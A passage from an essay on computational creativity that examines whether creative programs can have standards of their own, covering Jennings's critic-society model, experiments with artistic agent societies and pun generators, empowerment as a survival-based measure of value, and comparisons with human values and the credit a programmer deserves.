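E_typical contains what critics generally like, and E₁ to E_N contain how particular critics differ from this. E_own contains the creator's own standards and starts out empty. Until it fills up, the creator forms its opinions by combining the critics' opinions, giving more weight to critics it likes. This affinity may depend on how similar or popular a critic is, or on whether the critic has praised the creator's work. Critics can send a rating, an improved version of a work, or their reasons.

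Jennings takes the ways of filling E_own from human psychology. The creator remembers works that earned unexpectedly high praise and cannot let its average opinion of them drop too far. If the critics turn against such a work, the creator has to find its own reason to keep liking it. When a critic asks it to explain a judgement, it may give an oversimplified reason and then apply that reason to later works. Once it has some standards of its own, it may adjust them to stay fairly close to those of several critics it likes without matching any of them.

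Suppose critic 1 uses weights of 0.7 for symmetry and 0.3 for complexity, while critic 2 uses the reverse. Critic 1 initially has 80% of the influence on the creator's opinion, but this share drops to 20% after its relationship with the creator worsens.

| Image | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Creator at first | After the falling-out | With a bonus for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blue) | **0.69** | 0.41 | **0.63** | 0.47 | **0.67** |
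| B | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.41 | **0.69** | 0.47 | **0.63** | 0.63 |

Image A is the creator's greatest success, and the creator's score for it must not fall below 0.6. The creator finds that A is the only blue image, so it adds 0.2 to its score for anything blue. It will then favour blue pictures, although neither critic scores images on colour. The programmer supplied the ability to detect colour and the rule that protects past successes, but not the preference for blue.

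A creator with only one critic at first just repeats that critic's opinions. The critic can steer any standards the creator later develops, by giving erratic ratings or asking for explanations until a suitable preference appears. Jennings compares the result to the critic's reflection in a fun-house mirror. With several critics, one change of opinion may cancel another, or many small changes may add up to a sudden revision, which would make the creator much harder for any one critic to manipulate.

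A system can be hard to manipulate without being autonomous, as the weather is. Jennings leaves this question open, and he concedes that the creator he describes changes only in reaction to others, whereas people sometimes set out to change their own standards. Who wrote the critics may also matter more than how many there are. A programmer who wrote all of them could influence the creator by changing the whole society.

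The phrase "without explicit directions" is also unclear about whether code counts as direction. Suppose a program shifts 0.1 of the weight from symmetry to complexity whenever the last ten images it has scored average above 0.8. It scores images and changes its standards without anyone's input, and nothing about it is random. This trivial program passes the test unless code counts as direction, in which case every program fails, including the one Jennings describes.

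A more useful test, suggested by Jennings's discussion of critics, is whether someone outside the running system can lead it to standards they choose. The trivial program fails because anyone can shift its weights by showing it enough high-scoring images. This test measures control and, unlike the regress argument, can produce different results for different programs.

Jennings also addresses the regress in which searching for better standards requires an objective, and choosing that objective requires another. He proposes that the ultimate objective emerges from the interactions between creators. This does not refute step 5, since a programmer still has to write the rules for affinity and pride, but it shows how those rules could let the society determine the preferences themselves.

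### Partial tests

Jennings presented his model as a sketch that still needed testing. Later researchers have tested parts of it, though the term "creative autonomy" has not kept a single meaning. For example, the 2017 paper *Creative Autonomy Through Salience and Multidominance in Interactive Music Systems* applies the term to a system that improvises with a musician, and defines it by novelty and responsiveness to the musician.

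Hantula and Linkola, in *Towards Goal-aware Collaboration in Artistic Agent Societies*, cite Jennings and come closest to autonomous change. Their agents evolve images, and each has a measure of the image (either its range of colours or its fractal dimension) and a target for that measure:

value = 1 − |target − measurement| / (maximum − minimum)

On a scale from 0 to 1, an image that measures 0.6 has a value of 0.9 for an agent whose target is 0.5. If the agent moves its target to 0.9, the image's value drops to 0.7. Half of an image's final score comes from this value and half from novelty.

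An agent's tendency to change its target grows as it views images, and grows faster when its own images score badly or other agents make images close to its target. Once this tendency passes a threshold, the agent picks a new target in a less explored area, based partly on which partners it could still work with there. Agents that could also temporarily adapt their targets to a partner were more likely to reach good results together, and the strategic changes of target affected the society as a whole.

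Each agent determines when to move, but Hantula and Linkola set the threshold for moving and the formula behind it. An agent that measures colour can never switch to measuring fractal dimension. *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (2026) argues that a system needs "rescoping", the ability to change the frame in which it works, and these agents move only within theirs. They might also fail the manipulation test, since other agents could drive one away from its target by sending it many similar images.

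In *Modelling the Socialization of Creative Agents in a Master-Apprentice Setting*, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2019) write that their approach had already achieved creative autonomy. The "master" is an evolutionary algorithm that turns film titles into food puns, such as "Beauty and the Beets", and scores them on sound, meaning and the number of words changed. The "apprentice" is a neural network that learns from the master's puns, from puns people posted online, or from both. People rated the titles, and the table shows how many had an average rating above the midpoint.

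| Source of the titles | Contains a pun | Humorous |
|---|---|---|
| Master | 92.5% | 62.5% |
| Apprentice taught only by the master | 78.3% | 31.7% |
| Apprentice taught by the master, by people's puns the master approved of, and by its own approved work | **93.3%** | 56.7% |
| Apprentice taught only by people's puns | 86.7% | **66.7%** |

The master rejected some titles even from the apprentice that had learned only from it. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar conclude that this apprentice had acquired a different sense of what is good. But the apprentices only produce titles and never evaluate them, and the master would also reject titles from a poor imitator. The master's fitness function and the collection of human puns stayed fixed, and the experimenters decided when to retrain the apprentices and on what. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar suggest a richer society in which the master, too, would come under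 pressure to change its standards.

Larger simulated societies now exist, but their agents are less flexible. Motz, Verhoef and Saunders (2026) ran up to 250 curious agents in *A Training-Free Novelty Detection Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Social Creativity Simulations*, while earlier simulations with this kind of novelty detection had at most about 20. As in Saunders and Gero's simulation, an agent's preferred level of novelty never changes. Motz and colleagues describe learning by the agents, including preferences that drift over time, as perhaps the largest open question.

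A society can also hold its members back. *Social Reality Construction via Active Inference* (2026) simulates agents that change one another's view of the world through the works they create. Each agent tries to depart from what its neighbours expect, but learning from them pulls its model back and limits how far it can go. Several critics might therefore protect a creator from any one of them while still keeping it close to the average.

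None of these experiments directly tests Jennings's main claim. One could test it by having a critic try to teach a creator a particular preference, such as a liking for blue, and recording how the success rate changes as more critics join.

### Values that serve survival

Jennings looks for independence in a system's relations with others, whereas Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, look for it in what is at stake for the system itself. They imagine asking The Painting Fool why it painted a portrait in a certain way. An honest answer would be that a newspaper article had set its simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer had told it to, and the programmer wanted an interesting backstory for the picture. The questions end with the purpose of that backstory, which was to make the program seem more creative, so the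 first answer was itself meant to support that appearance.

Guckelsberger and colleagues think the questions can have a proper end. They draw on enactivism, a theory of mind which holds that living things make sense of the world by acting in it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar needs it to survive, so sugar is good for the bacterium whether or not anyone has assigned sugar a value. On this view, a system's values are its own only if they serve its continued existence. To have such values, the system must meet two conditions from Froese and Ziemke. It must produce and maintain itself as a distinct unit, as a cell does, and it must regulate its behaviour according to how close it is to the limits of survival.

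This is a stricter demand than survival of the fittest. Tierra's programs disappear if they fail to copy themselves, but they do not detect that they are about to be deleted and change their behavior. Curiosity is not enough either. Guckelsberger and colleagues discuss robots that seek moderately novel tunes and find no connection between this preference and the robots' survival. They ask why such a robot should look for new experiences instead of hiding in a dark room.

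As a promising way to put the theory into practice, they name empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can affect what it will later sense. Its standard definition is:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors register afterwards, and p(a) gives the probability of choosing each action. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the action reveals about the later reading. If chance plays no part, empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Take a robot that can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and can tell the cells apart:

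| Situation | Possible outcomes after one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| End of a corridor | 2 | 1 bit |
| Empty battery | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that can't affect anything can't obtain energy or protect itself, so Guckelsberger and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for the ability to survive. They report that simulated agents that maximised empowerment also adapted to threats.

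But the designer chose this measure too. Guckelsberger and colleagues ask when other built-in motivations reflect the system's goals and when they reflect the designer's, and the same question applies to empowerment. Suppose the robot's charger is at the end of the corridor. A robot that looks one step ahead stays on the open floor, where its empowerment is higher, until its battery runs out. One that looks far enough ahead calculates that staying will reduce its empowerment to 0 bits, so it goes to recharge. The designer decides how far ahead the robot looks, as well as what it can sense and do.

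A defender can answer that the formula is only an attempt to describe what matters to the robot. Whatever the designer writes, a robot that never recharges will stop. This is a good answer for a system that maintains itself, because the facts can show that its designer's formula is wrong. But a robot whose owner replaces its battery and repairs its wheels doesn't maintain itself, and a program that can be restarted from a backup copy has even less at stake.

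The theory is also hard to apply to people. A hunger striker may die for a cause, and most of us would say the cause was the striker's own. One could reply that staying alive makes someone an agent, who can then come to value other things, but then survival no longer determines which of those values are the agent's own. Guckelsberger and colleagues admit that a large gap remains between their minimal agents and human creativity.

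### The comparison with human values

The regress argument applies almost unchanged to people, who did not choose the process that gave them their first values either. A person who gives up a value usually does so because of other values, and the earliest of these came from genes and upbringing. Guckelsberger and colleagues likewise describe human values as the product of a network of influences.

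Boden's example of shininess shows how far people can move from an inherited taste. Some groups avoid shiny things as vulgar, and she thinks they do so because most people like them. Their taste still depends on the inherited one, since it would make no sense if nobody liked shine, but it would be odd to say that it belongs to natural selection and not to them. If people had to choose their starting point to have values of their own, nobody would have any. The regress argument therefore can't show by itself that a program's values are not its own.

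The comparison is limited because natural selection has no purpose. Suppose a jewellery company had secretly edited a woman's genes before birth so that she would love shiny things and buy its products. Her taste might feel the same to her as anyone else's, and she could still come to reject it. Yet many people would say that the company had interfered with her in a way that evolution did not. A programmer has a purpose too, though not necessarily a selfish one. The regress argument leaves out this part of the result's origin, that someone intended it.

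A programmer also has more control over a program than natural selection has over a person. Natural selection can't restore a living person's earlier tastes, but a programmer can usually stop a program, reload last week's weights or replace M. Many of the systems in earlier sections include an anchor for this kind of correction. So even if a program's values could be its own in the way a person's are, the programmer might still be able to overrule them.

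The question of who deserves credit also remains. Nobody credits natural selection for a Jackson Pollock painting, partly because it isn't a person who could receive credit, but at least one person has a claim to an evolved picture. Boden thinks it would be bizarre to credit the robots if experts could still recognise Brown's style in their drawings, but losing his style would not be enough reason to credit them, since he would still have shaped the fitness function. *Extended Creativity*, a framework from 2025, treats autonomy as a matter of degree that depends partly on how observers interpret a system's behaviour, so people with the same facts may assign credit differently.

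*An institutional approach to computational social creativity*, from 2016, proposes a more measurable test, which compares how often the programmer or user makes changes with how often the system does. But a simple count can mislead. Suppose a program adjusts its weights a thousand times to agree better with people's choices, and its programmer then changes M once so that it rewards disagreement. The program has made a thousand times as many changes, but the programmer's one change reverses the purpose of every later adjustment.
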